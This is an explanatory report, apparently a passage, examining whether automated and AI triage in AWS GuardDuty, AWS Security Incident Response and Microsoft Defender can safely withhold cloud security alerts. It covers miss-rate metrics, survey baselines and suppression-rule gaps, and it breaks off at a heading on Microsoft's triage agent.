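# AI threat detection in the cloud: can automated triage be trusted to withhold alerts?

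## How a cloud alert reaches a person, and how misses are counted

Cloud threat detection is the automated search for signs of attack in the records a cloud platform keeps of its own use. Platforms such as those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, and their customers' activity produces far more records than any team could read. Detection software scans the records and produces an alert when it finds something suspicious. An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives and investigates its alerts. SOCs are usually small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the security-training organisation SANS, found that the most common size was two to ten people.

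Software has long produced the alerts, and increasingly it also handles triage, the first decision about whether to close an alert or pass it to a person for investigation. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of the 444 security staff surveyed were using AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. A withheld alert is one that software generates and automation then keeps from human responders. Most withheld alerts are harmless, which is why they are withheld, but if one belongs to an attack, nobody is looking where the attack would show.

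### What a cloud platform records

People and programs give a cloud platform instructions through its application programming interface (API). Creating a user, starting a virtual machine and opening a storage folder to the public are all API calls. The log of account and API activity shows who made each call, when, and from what internet address. Network records show which machines connected to each other and how much data they exchanged, so a database server that suddenly sends gigabytes to an unfamiliar address would appear there. Process records show which programs started inside a machine and what they did.

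Gaps in these records limit every later step. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model program that investigates alerts at Amazon Web Services, working largely from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of API activity. The program correctly dismissed 73.4% of benign alerts overall, but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. Begimher and colleagues attribute the weaker result to CloudTrail, which records little about what happens inside a machine.

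An attack also tends to cross from one log into another. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, describes an intruder who steals a login session, exchanges it for a credential to the live systems, and uses that to reach a program that reads data it should not. Each step appears in a different system's log, and none is conclusive alone. Correlation software combines several weak pieces of evidence about the same account, machine or period into one stronger alert. Canale tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 35 log sources and 415,040 recorded events a day. When suspicion of one account, machine or service also raised suspicion of those linked to it, the share of multi-layer attacks found rose from 62% to 81%, with the same allowance of ten false alarms a day. Canale acknowledges that this is a best case, because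 the simulation had every log switched on and every identifier intact.

### Rules and learned baselines

A detection rule raises an alert when activity meets a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as an account signing in from a blocklisted address or anyone turning off logging. Rules take little compute to run, and an analyst can see exactly why one fired. However, they detect only what their authors thought of, and they fire just as readily when an administrator has a good reason for the same action.

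Software that uses a learned baseline instead records what each account, device or service normally does over a period, then raises an alert when behaviour departs from that. Canale's baselines flagged pairings never seen before (an engineer opening a particular database for the first time) and volumes far from the average. This method can catch attacks nobody foresaw, but it can also raise alerts on harmless changes such as a product launch or a new employee. Detection also depends on what each baseline covers. In Canale's simulation, the software missed bulk theft of data from a single system until Canale added a separate baseline for each account, table and hour.

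With both methods, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts where intrusions are very rare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how teams edit their detection rules, credits this point to the researcher Axelsson. In an environment with 415,040 events a day, a detector that erred on one harmless event in a thousand would produce about 415 false alerts daily, and on most days there might be no attack at all.

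In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about one in ten thousand related to a successful attack. At least another 27% came from failed attempts. About 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what it should but the activity had a legitimate business reason. More precise rules would not remove many of these, because telling them apart from attacks requires knowledge of the organisation. The centre runs an unusually open network, and the researchers do not expect its figures to hold everywhere.

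The analyst who receives an alert looks up the account and machine involved, checks what else happened around that time, then either closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security operations center (SOC) where 80% of the alerts that called for action came from cloud infrastructure. A high-severity alert there took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. More than half of 596 sampled alerts there were first-time occurrences, so the analyst had no earlier case to go by.

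### Where evidence can stop

Between an attacker's action and a human reader there are five places where the evidence can come to a halt.

1. No alert exists. The relevant log was off, no rule covered the behaviour, or someone had narrowed the rule that would have fired. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched to their data. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, the exceptions that maintainers write into rules to quieten false alarms accumulate and persist.

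2. The detection service ranks the alert low. Severity is the rank a service gives an alert for its potential harm, and a team that works from the top of the list may never get to the bottom. In an analysis of 25 million alerts published by The Hacker News (2026), nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts.

3. A suppression rule archives it. This is a stored filter that automatically archives or resolves every new alert matching it, and Amazon offers such filters to its cloud customers. Someone decides once, and the filter applies the decision to every later match, including one that an attacker sets off.

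4. A triage model closes it. In automatic closure, software decides alert by alert that no person needs to look.

5. It waits unread in the queue. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reported an average of 55 minutes between an alert firing and an analyst picking it up, with a median of 23. For comparison, Kohgadai cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they enter.

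An archived or closed alert stays on file, so someone can check it later. If no alert was ever created, only the raw logs remain, for as long as the organisation keeps them. Problems at one stage can also cause misses at another. Of the 250 people in the survey that Kohgadai describes, 40% had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. If a rule is switched off, threats that only it would have detected produce no alert, and a count of the triage model's mistakes would not include them.

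### How much people leave unread

Almost no team reads every alert, so it would be unfair to compare automated triage with one that does. Many figures have been published on how much real teams leave unread, but the actual amount is hard to establish.

The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, makes the common claim that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated and cites the SANS 2025 survey. But the published report of that survey, sponsored by the software company Elastic, contains no figure for uninvestigated alerts, and neither does the 2026 edition. The number may come from unpublished responses, and without them it is weak evidence.

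Other surveys do give a share, but a company with an interest in the answer paid for each one. Security Magazine's *Why SOC Managers are Overwhelmed by Alerts* (2016) covered an early example from Intel Security. The recent sponsors all sell AI for security teams. Prophet Security has published two surveys, the one above and an earlier one covered in Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025). Crogl commissioned a survey from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and CIO Dive reported the results. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers Vectra AI's survey, and Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (2026) covers Dropzone AI's.

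| Year | Who paid | Who answered | Share of alerts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Intel Security | nearly 400 practitioners, several countries | 25% not sufficiently investigated | Security Magazine |
| 2025 | Prophet Security | nearly 300 security leaders and practitioners | 40% not investigated | Kohgadai |
| 2026 | Vectra AI | 1,450 practitioners and managers worldwide | 63% unaddressed | TechIntelPro |
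| 2026 | Crogl | 649 IT and security practitioners, North America | 63% not investigated | CIO Dive |
| 2026 | Prophet Security | 250 security leaders and practitioners | 28% on average, median 22% | Kohgadai |
| 2026 | Dropzone AI | security leaders | 55% never investigated or validated | Kelly |

The respondents were probably not all counting the same thing. In Crogl's survey the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day, while the median organisation in Prophet's 2026 survey receives about 100. TechSpective (2026) reports that seven people handle the 4,330. If they investigate 37% of them, each person investigates about 229 a day, which would take 38 hours at ten minutes per alert. Either software does most of that work or respondents count a brief look as an investigation.

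Every recent sponsor benefits from a high number, so the lowest recent average, 28%, is the cautious baseline for judging automation. Even that figure is still concerning, because 60% of respondents in the same survey said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning it risked exposing customer data, stopping systems or disrupting the business.

Analysts also misjudge some of the alerts they read. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks under time pressure. The estimate should be treated with some caution because it comes from Amazon staff who were comparing people with their own program. Laboratory work suggests that real attacks are harder to recognise when they are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a study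 by Dutt and colleagues in which one group trained on alerts that were 52% real and another on alerts that were 12% real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, and the group used to frequent attacks caught more of them. In a working SOC, far fewer than 12% of alerts are real attacks.

Together, these figures give a rough human baseline. A team that leaves 28% of its alerts unread and recognises 85–90% of the attacks in the rest misses 35–39% of attack-related alerts, assuming attacks are as common among the unread alerts as among the others. They are probably less common there, since teams tend to read high-severity alerts first, so the true figure may well be lower.

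### Four ways to count

Triage sorts alerts into two groups, and each group contains some mistakes. Write *TP* (true positives) for the attack-related alerts that it passes to a person and *FN* (false negatives) for those it closes. Write *FP* (false positives) for the benign alerts that it passes on and *TN* (true negatives) for those it closes. Three of the measures that Tsegai and colleagues use follow directly:

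- False-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of attack-related alerts that triage wrongly closes.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts reaching a person that do relate to an attack.
- Closure reliability = TN / (TN + FN), the share of closed alerts that were in fact benign. Statisticians call it negative predictive value.

The alert budget brings in the team's time. It is the number of false alarms a day, *B*, that the team can afford to investigate. To score a detection system against it, Canale ranks the alerts from most to least suspicious and works down the list until the false alarms exceed *B* a day:

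- Recall within budget *B* = attacks found by that point / all attacks.

The budget can change which detection method performs better. In Canale's simulation, a set of 29 fixed patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within a budget of 100 a day, the same patterns found 1%. A method that combined weak signals and gave more weight to rare ones found 49% within a budget of ten a day.

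Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 20 of which relate to attacks. Automated triage closes 90% of the benign alerts and 2 of the attack-related ones.

| | Closed | Passed to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,982 | 998 | 9,980 |
| Attack-related | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 8,984 | 1,016 | 10,000 |

Closure reliability is 8,982/8,984, or 99.98%. The false-negative rate is 2/20, or 10%. Both numbers are correct, and a vendor could quote either, but they leave very different impressions. The first is so high mainly because attacks are rare. A program that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would have a closure reliability of 9,980/10,000, or 99.8%, and would miss every attack. The whole distance between blind closure and perfection is a fifth of a percentage point. The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

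1 − closure reliability = false-negative rate × (attack-related alerts / closed alerts)

Calculating the share of attacks missed from closure reliability requires knowing how many alerts were related to attacks. In live use, that number is usually unknown.

Precision in the example is 18/1,016, or 1.8%, so analysts still spend nearly all their time on false alarms. If the 10,000 alerts arrived in one day, reading the remaining 1,016 at ten minutes each would take about 169 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Even with 90% of the benign alerts closed, the 998 remaining false alarms would overwhelm a team with a budget of ten, and some of the 18 attack-related alerts would sit in the queue.

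Triage compares better with unaided analysts when the team can read every alert that triage passes on. On the rough baseline above, analysts working without triage would read 7,200 of the 10,000 alerts and miss seven or eight of the 20 that matter. With triage, they would read 1,016. Triage would wrongly close two of the 20, and the analysts would overlook two or three of the other 18, so four or five would be missed in total. Triage that wrongly closes one attack-related alert in ten can therefore still leave an organisation safer than it was, with about a seventh of the reading.

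### Missed alerts and lost attacks

An attack case is one whole attack, which may produce several alerts. Canale counts a detected case as lost only when no alert from it is left for an analyst to see. The false-negative rate doesn't measure how many cases are lost. In the example, triage closed two of the 20 attack-related alerts, a false-negative rate of 10%. Suppose those 20 alerts came from four attacks. If each attack produced five alerts, no case is lost, though closing the two alerts may delay the discovery or hide a useful detail. If two of the attacks produced nine alerts each and the other two produced one each, closing the two single alerts loses half the cases.

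Real attacks can be at least as uneven in the number of alerts they set off. In November 2021 an intruder broke into a database server at the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, then used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. That case set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for a single kind of login attempt. A triage model could have closed a thousand of these and the case would still have reached an analyst. If a more careful intruder had set off only one alert, a model that closed that alert and passed on all the others would have a false-negative rate below 0.1%, but it would have missed one of the two attacks. Measurements of missed cases are scarcer than measurements of missed alerts, but in Canale's simulation a language model without a fixed policy to restrain it erased 31–44% of the attack cases it was shown.

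## Amazon: suppression rules and a service that filters 99% of findings

Amazon GuardDuty is the threat detection service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). When it detects unexpected activity that could be malicious, it produces a finding, Amazon's word for an alert. Customers can write suppression rules to hide findings they do not want to see. They can also use AWS Security Incident Response, which triages findings and, by Amazon's account, filters out more than 99% of them. Either a rule or this service can keep the only sign of an attack from reaching a person. A suppression rule can also stop GuardDuty from connecting the findings it hides with others.

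### How GuardDuty produces a finding

According to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs*, GuardDuty analyses three kinds of record for every customer: the CloudTrail log of API calls, records of network traffic, and machines' domain name lookups. It takes its own copy of each directly from AWS, so customers get this basic coverage even if they have never set up logging. Optional protection plans add other records, such as who reads the files in a storage bucket or which programs run inside a machine. Customers without the plan that records running programs have much the same blind spot that Begimher and colleagues found in CloudTrail.

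GuardDuty discards the records as soon as it has analysed them. If it misses an attack, an investigator can reconstruct what happened only from logs the customer kept separately.

GuardDuty can detect some threats without any information about the customer. It checks activity against threat intelligence, which here means lists of internet addresses and domains that attackers use. AWS compiles some of the lists and gets others from security companies such as Proofpoint and CrowdStrike. A machine that contacts a listed address can set off a finding on the day the customer enables GuardDuty.

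GuardDuty relies on a learned baseline for activity that no list covers. AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity* describes the model that AWS introduced for this in 2021, a variational autoencoder. This kind of neural network learns which examples are likely by learning to compress and rebuild them. Here, the examples are the API calls that users make in an account. When an engineer makes a call for the first time, the model estimates whether it fits that person's normal work, so a call doesn't have to cause an alert just because it is new.

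AWS gives the example of a user who lists database tables and looks up database snapshots (stored copies). Neither the user nor anyone else in the account normally does this, and the calls come from a network that nobody in the account has used before. The finding shows which calls were unusual and whether they succeeded, alongside the usual behaviour of the user and the whole account.

A baseline takes time to form. AWS's good-practice guide, *Amazon GuardDuty*, advises new customers to use the 30-day free trial to understand what the model treats as normal, though the model may need more or less time than that. According to AWS, GuardDuty grades past behaviour by how often it occurs. The lowest grade covers anything a user does less than once a month, which would take more than a month of records to identify. Rules and threat intelligence produce findings in the meantime. GuardDuty does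 not analyse anything that happened before the customer enabled it, so the model could learn an existing intruder's activity as normal.

The 2021 model also cut alerts about anomalous account activity by an average of more than 50% compared with anomaly detection alone, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021). Fewer alerts are an improvement if the missing ones were about harmless activity. To show that, AWS would have to count the attacks that each version missed, but the 50% figure covers only the volume of alerts.

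GuardDuty then ranks the finding. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty features* defines four levels of severity:

- Low: suspicious or malicious activity that some defence blocked before it compromised anything.
- Medium: suspicious activity that someone should investigate, such as behaviour that departs from the baseline.
- High: an attacker has compromised a machine or account and is using it.
- Critical: a high-confidence threat that needs immediate attention.

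The definition of Low can mislead. The user who explored the databases triggered a discovery finding, named after the stage of an attack in which an intruder looks around. AWS rates unusual discovery calls Low by default. But this user's calls succeeded rather than being blocked, and AWS describes the activity as highly suspicious. Unusual calls that create access keys or switch off logging are Medium by default, and only those typical of stealing, disrupting or destroying data are High. A team that waits for High findings may therefore not learn of an intruder until data is already being stolen.

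### What a suppression rule does

GuardDuty normally shows a finding in its own console and also sends it to other services. EventBridge, an AWS service that passes events between programs, can turn the finding into a ticket or a chat message. Security Hub collects findings from several security tools in one place. A team may work from tickets, chat or Security Hub and rarely open the GuardDuty console.

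AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* explains that a suppression rule consists of conditions a finding must meet, such as a particular type of finding and a particular machine. GuardDuty still produces each matching finding but archives it immediately instead of sending it to Security Hub, EventBridge, Detective (AWS's investigation service) or S3 (its storage service). The finding stays in the archive for 90 days, where anyone with access can look it up.

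GuardDuty deletes suppressed findings after 90 days. AWS tells customers who want to keep findings longer to have EventBridge copy them into storage, but GuardDuty never sends suppressed findings to EventBridge. Unless someone exports them another way, an organisation that discovers an intrusion after four months will have no copy of the findings its rules hid when the intrusion began.

AWS recommends writing suppression rules only for findings that have repeatedly turned out to be false alarms. A typical case is a vulnerability scanner, a program that an organisation runs to look for weaknesses in its own machines. GuardDuty reports the scanner's activity as port scanning. A rule can archive the port-scan findings from the machines running the scanner and leave all other findings alone.

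Even AWS's own example suppression rules leave gaps. GuardDuty produces a finding when someone uses a virtual machine's temporary credentials from outside AWS, because a thief would use them that way. Companies that route their cloud traffic through a gateway in their own offices trigger the same finding. AWS suggests a rule that archives findings of this type when they come from the gateway's address. The rule would also archive the finding if an intruder in the office network used stolen credentials through that gateway.

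The suggested rule for bastion hosts is looser. A bastion host is a machine that administrators log in through from outside, so it attracts a lot of password guessing. The rule archives findings about password guessing against any machine with a chosen tag, such as "devops". It applies whether or not a guess succeeded, and it also covers any machine given that tag later.

Most organisations would probably be worse off without suppression rules, since analysts who close the same harmless finding every day have less time for the others. But it matters how much each rule covers, and AWS has made both narrow and broad rules easier to write. AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty*, in the edition for its China regions, dates wildcards to December 2025 and filtering on any field of a finding to April 2026. An extra field can limit a rule to one known program, while a carelessly placed wildcard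 can suppress findings that nobody meant to suppress.

An administrator can get some idea of what a suppression rule would hide by first running the same conditions as an ordinary filter over existing findings. AWS offers a similar test for Custom Detection Rules, a library of ready-made rules for activity that is routine in one account but alarming in another. According to the September 2026 notice in IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements*, customers can use a dry-run mode to count how often one of these rules would fire before it produces any findings. Customers choose which rules to enable in which accounts, so they may need fewer suppression rules.

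Suppression affects later detection too. Customers can have GuardDuty scan a virtual machine for malware when a finding suggests an infection, but a suppressed finding does not start a scan.

### How a hidden finding can prevent a critical one

The larger effect is on Extended Threat Detection, GuardDuty's correlation feature, which AWS turns on for all GuardDuty customers at no extra charge. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection* says the feature combines findings with events that look harmless by themselves, which AWS calls weak signals. If a series of these within a rolling 24-hour window resembles an attack, GuardDuty adds one Critical finding for the whole sequence. AWS's *GuardDuty attack sequence finding types* lists five kinds of sequence: one concerns stolen credentials, one stored data, and three groups of machines or containers.

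This can turn several minor findings near the bottom of an analyst's queue into one at the top. But because the feature uses a rolling window, an intruder who waits a few days between steps may escape it. The feature also depends on which protection plans the customer has enabled. Without the storage plan, GuardDuty can detect that someone has loosened the access rules on a storage bucket, but it is much less likely to detect data then leaving the bucket.

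Extended Threat Detection ignores archived findings, including those that an analyst archives by hand. This is sensible because a company's own nightly scans can look like the first step of an attack, and if GuardDuty counted them, it might produce a stream of false critical findings. But the exclusion also applies to findings from a real attack that match a suppression rule.

One of AWS's own scenarios shows how this could happen in Amazon's Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), which manages clusters of machines that run packaged programs, called containers, side by side. An intruder exploits a program in one container, obtains a token with high privileges, and uses it to read the cluster's secrets, such as stored passwords.

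Suppose a company runs a monitoring program that uses the Docker socket, a channel for controlling the containers on a machine. An intruder could use the same channel to take over other containers, so GuardDuty produces a finding when a program inside a container uses it. The company knows its monitoring program is harmless, so it writes a suppression rule. The table shows how two versions of the rule handle an invented attack in which each step produces a finding. The narrow version archives Docker socket findings only if they come from the monitoring program's exact file. The broad version archives every finding about the cluster.

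| Time | What the intruder does | Finding under the narrow rule | Finding under the broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Breaks into a web application's container and starts a malicious program | Active | Archived |
| 11:00 | Uses the Docker socket to enter another container and copy its token | Active | Archived |
| 15:00 | Uses the token to read the cluster's secrets | Active | Archived |
| Outcome | | Three findings to combine, which can produce a critical one | No findings to combine |

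The narrow rule identifies the monitoring program by its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The intruder's program has a different fingerprint, so its finding stays active. AWS also lets customers identify a program by its location on disk, but this is less strict because the rule would archive findings from any program an intruder put in the same place.

Under the broad rule, the team receives none of the three findings, and GuardDuty cannot use them to detect the sequence. AWS warns customers about this rule. GuardDuty might still catch something, because API calls also count as signals and a suppression rule archives only findings, but the warning suggests that customers should not rely on that.

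The effect of a rule between these two is harder to predict. If the company archived all Docker socket findings, whatever program caused them, only the 11:00 finding would disappear. The remaining two might or might not be enough to produce a critical finding. AWS describes its correlation algorithms as proprietary, so an administrator cannot tell which from the documentation.

The loss would also be hard to discover afterwards. An analyst reviewing the archive would see three separate findings and might reasonably judge each one minor. The critical finding would be missing because GuardDuty never produced it, so a false-negative rate calculated from the archived findings would omit it.

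### Triage by AWS Security Incident Response

AWS Security Incident Response puts software and AWS's own engineers between the findings and the customer. AWS describes the process in four steps:

1. The service collects findings from GuardDuty and, through Security Hub, from the tools of other security companies such as CrowdStrike.
2. Software triages the findings using threat intelligence and information about the customer.
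3. If a finding looks like a threat, engineers from AWS's Customer Incident Response Team investigate it.
4. The service escalates confirmed threats to the customer. After a false alarm, AWS updates the triage software and the suppression rules in GuardDuty and Security Hub.

The information about the customer includes its known internet addresses and the users and roles in its accounts, according to AWS's list of features. AWS's *Detect and Analyze* explains that staff also ask customers whether a finding reflects expected behaviour, then customise the service so that they need to ask less often. Yang and colleagues found that analysts need knowledge of the organisation to tell benign triggers from attacks, and this information supplies some of it. But relying on it could also help an intruder go unnoticed, because the activity of someone who has taken over a familiar account and connects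 from a familiar address may look much like expected behaviour.

The software can filter out a finding before an engineer sees it. AWS says that its automation and its response team analyse all findings from the supported tools, but *Setup proactive response and alert triaging workflows* specifies that automation triages the low-priority ones. Customers choose whether to turn this triage on. Containment, such as isolating a machine, is also off until the customer grants permission, so by default the service can filter findings but cannot interfere with the customer's systems.

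AWS calls its triage method "deterministic evaluation logic", meaning that it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same finding and customer information. This makes a decision easier to check, because an engineer can repeat it and trace the condition responsible, whereas a language model may answer differently on a second run. But if a rule mistakenly treats an address as safe, the software may repeat the error for finding after finding from that address. The answers can also change over months, since AWS refines the rules to fit each customer's activity.

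AI has a clearer role later in the process. AWS (2025) added an AI agent in November 2025 that starts work when someone creates a case. The agent requests missing details from the customer, collects evidence from CloudTrail and other sources, and summarises it under the supervision of AWS's engineers. Because it works only on cases, it cannot recover a finding that triage has already filtered out. AWS also mentions using "AI-driven analysis" with expert oversight to decide what to escalate, so it is not entirely clear which parts of triage use fixed rules and which use AI.

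The feedback in the fourth step should reduce false alarms, but it is less likely to correct missed threats. When engineers investigate a harmless finding, AWS adjusts the filters to remove similar ones. But if the software wrongly filters out a real threat, there may be no case to investigate, and AWS would learn of the mistake only if the attack came to light some other way. The filters could therefore grow steadily broader, much as exceptions to detection rules do in *The Exclusion Ratchet*. If AWS makes the adjustment with a GuardDuty suppression rule, the rule also removes future matches from Extended Threat Detection.

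### What "over 99%" leaves open

According to AWS's product page, the service "filters over 99% of findings processed" and opens cases for the ones that matter most. The figure measures how much reading the service saves, but it is very weak evidence of how many attacks the service misses.

If 20 of 10,000 findings relate to real attacks, as in the earlier example, a service that filters out 99% of the findings lets 100 through. The table gives three of the possible results.

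| Real threats passed on | Real threats filtered out | False-negative rate | Closure reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 99.90% |
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 99.80% |

All three fit the 99% figure equally well. So would a program that forwarded 100 findings at random, and about four times in five it would forward none of the 20 real threats.

The 99% figure does limit how many real threats the service can catch if such threats are common. If 200 of the 10,000 findings related to attacks, a service that passed on 100 findings would miss at least half of the 200. If only 20 did, the service could pass on all of them or none.

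The cautious baseline from the surveys, 28% of alerts left unread, is a rough target. The service would improve on it if its false-negative rate were below 28%, which here means filtering out no more than five of the 20. The team would also have to read all 100 remaining findings, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The real target is probably stricter, because teams tend to read the most severe alerts first.

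AWS's product page, feature list and technical guide for the service give no false-negative rate, so they don't show how often it filters out real threats. The results from Begimher and colleagues can't be used to estimate that rate, because they tested a language-model investigator and AWS describes this filter as deterministic.

AWS could at least partly measure how often its triage software filters out signs of a real attack, because its engineers also work on attacks that customers report themselves. For each confirmed attack, they could check whether the software had earlier filtered out a related finding. The resulting count would be a minimum, because it would leave out attacks that nobody noticed, but it would be much more informative than the share of findings filtered.

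Triage determines whether the customer gets a case. A filtered finding should remain active in GuardDuty unless a suppression rule also applies, so the customer's own staff could still read it and catch a mistake. However, a customer may well pay for triage in order to stop reading findings, and then the filtered ones are in effect withheld.

### AI-powered investigations in GuardDuty

On 23 June 2026, AWS released a preview of AI-powered investigations, which examine an individual finding, the affected machines or accounts, and related activity from the previous 90 days. According to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026), each investigation takes minutes and produces a disposition, which is a judgement of how real the threat is, with a confidence score. It also recommends next steps, which can include suppressing the finding.

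The investigations do not appear to close findings by themselves. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Investigation (Preview)*, an administrator requests an investigation and receives a report with a risk level, supporting evidence and suggested commands. AWS does not describe the software archiving the finding or writing a suppression rule, and it recommends human review because the analysis may contain errors. AWS's *CreateInvestigation*, a reference page for programmers, also describes the output as a summary with recommended next steps.

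The person who requests an investigation can add context. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Amazon GuardDuty Investigation Agent to Automate Threat Triage* (2026) gives the example of a note that an internet address belongs to an internal gateway. Such a note could prevent a false alarm, but it could also lead the software to dismiss an intruder who had come in through that gateway. The suppression rule for office traffic has the same weakness.

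A customer could use these investigations to close findings automatically. EventBridge can start an investigation when a finding appears, and the customer's own software could then archive any finding rated low risk. For now the quotas make this impractical. During the preview, AWS allows each account ten investigations a day and 100 in total, which InfoQ considers suited to manual triage. An account with 100 findings a day could have only a tenth of them investigated, and would use up its allowance in ten days.

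Anyone who built such a system would have to decide which parts of the report to trust. In a sample report in AWS's documentation, the risk level is Critical and the confidence High, but according to the explanation, the attack has not compromised any live resources. The sample is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often real reports contain such a mismatch. A person reading it would probably notice the mismatch, but a program that used only the risk level would not. Here the program would raise a false alarm, but if the risk level were low and the explanation alarming, it would archive a real attack.

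There is little evidence yet of how accurate the investigations are. Sena Yakut, a cloud security architect quoted by InfoQ, tried them on sample findings and got low risk ratings, as expected. Those ratings were correct because sample findings contain fictitious details, according to AWS's *Understanding and generating Amazon GuardDuty findings*. The trial therefore could not show whether the software would recognise an attack. AWS provides a script for simulating an attack in a dedicated test account, which would be a harder test.

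Yakut advises that people should still validate the results before acting to fix a problem. Human validation is arguably more important before archiving a finding, because someone will probably notice if software wrongly shuts down a machine, but wrongly archiving a finding causes no visible disruption.

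## Microsoft: low-severity alerts resolved by default, and an agent that closes cloud alerts

In February 2026 Microsoft began resolving some alerts by default, whereas Amazon's customers choose whether to write suppression rules or turn on automated triage. Microsoft also offers an AI agent that closes alerts it classifies as false, including alerts about cloud containers. Both features work inside Microsoft Defender XDR, which collects alerts from a company's email, computers, user accounts and cloud services, and groups related ones into incidents for analysts to investigate.

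### Built-in alert tuning

Microsoft calls suppression rules "alert tuning." Its *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) introduced 12 ready-made rules for informational and low-severity alerts from Defender for Office 365, the company's email security product. Four cover user actions, such as reporting a message as junk or phishing. Another four cover messages that Defender removed after delivery, and the last four cover the list of allowed and blocked senders and routine work by administrators.

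Administrators could review the rules from 25 January and switch them off before they took effect on 5 February. The notice is dated 28 January, so anyone who relied on it had eight days. Microsoft issued a second notice on 20 February with the same 12 rules and a new window, from 22 February to 3 March. Microsoft did not explain the new dates, which may have been for a second group of customers.

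When a rule matches, Defender resolves the alert and removes it from the queue. For selected alert types, Defender then runs an automated investigation in the background and reopens the alert as "New" if the results suggest a person should look at it. Amazon's suppression rules have no such safeguard. However, Microsoft does not specify which of the 12 types qualify, and reopening an alert depends on the investigation detecting the attack.

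The safeguard matters most for emails that users report as malware or phishing, because many of those reports are correct. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found that 11 of 93 randomly sampled emails that Microsoft employees had reported were malicious. The alerts about removed messages can matter too, because if Defender removes a malicious message an hour after delivery, someone may already have opened it. Adversary Lab (2026), in *Microsoft is auto-closing your alerts*, a newsletter for people who secure Microsoft's cloud, advises teams that track such removals to check those rules first.

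Microsoft has since added six rules for Defender for Endpoint, which protects computers and servers (Microsoft, 2026), and one for data loss prevention, which detects people sending or copying confidential data (Microsoft, 2026).

| Active from | Alerts covered | What Defender does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | 12 types of informational or low-severity email alert | Resolves them and investigates some in the background |
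| 18 February 2026 | Informational or low-severity endpoint alerts that match six rules | Resolves some and records others as behaviours |
| 12 October 2026 | Data loss prevention alerts | Records them as behaviours |

A behaviour is a record that analysts can search for, but it never enters the alert queue or creates an incident. The October rule has no severity limit, so it applies even to a data loss alert that is the only sign of a theft. Those alerts still appear in Purview, Microsoft's separate product for managing data. A team that works only from the Defender queue will no longer see them unless it disables the rule.

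None of these rules is specific to cloud workloads such as virtual machines and containers. Microsoft's *What's new*, a change log that runs to June 2026, lists built-in tuning only for Defender for Endpoint and Defender for Office 365. Defender for Endpoint also runs on servers, so its six rules may affect some cloud machines. Microsoft plans to cover more workloads and has promised customers notice and a chance to opt out each time.

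Recording an alert as a behaviour could also weaken correlation, much as Amazon's exclusion of archived findings does. A behaviour cannot open an incident, and Microsoft's notices do not make clear whether it can be added to an incident that another alert opened.

### Who decided to withhold the alert

When a rule is on by default unless the customer opts out, the organisation may have nobody who judged the alerts harmless there or even knows that the rule exists. If a customer writes its own suppression rule, someone has made that judgement and a colleague can ask them why. Adversary Lab raises this objection but accepts that the default rules help teams with too many low-severity email alerts. It recommends that experienced teams review every rule before accepting it.

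There is a reasonable case for the default. Microsoft handles alerts from many customers and can see which types rarely lead to anything. A small team may never write its own rules, or may switch off a detection rule, as some respondents in Kohgadai's survey had done. Switching off detection is worse than resolving alerts automatically, because a resolved alert stays on file. Customers can also disable any built-in rule at any time.

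But whether an alert is harmless often depends on the organisation, as Yang and colleagues found with benign triggers. Microsoft's notices also don't report how often alerts of these types were part of an attack. An administrator deciding whether to opt out has little more information than the alert's name and low severity.

Microsoft also describes a way to shorten the list analysts work through without withholding anything. A machine-learning model gives each incident a priority score from 0 to 100 and shows the main reasons for it. Incidents scoring below 15 appear in grey but stay open in the queue. Analysts may never reach them, but can read them if they have time.

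### What the Security Alert Triage Agent closes

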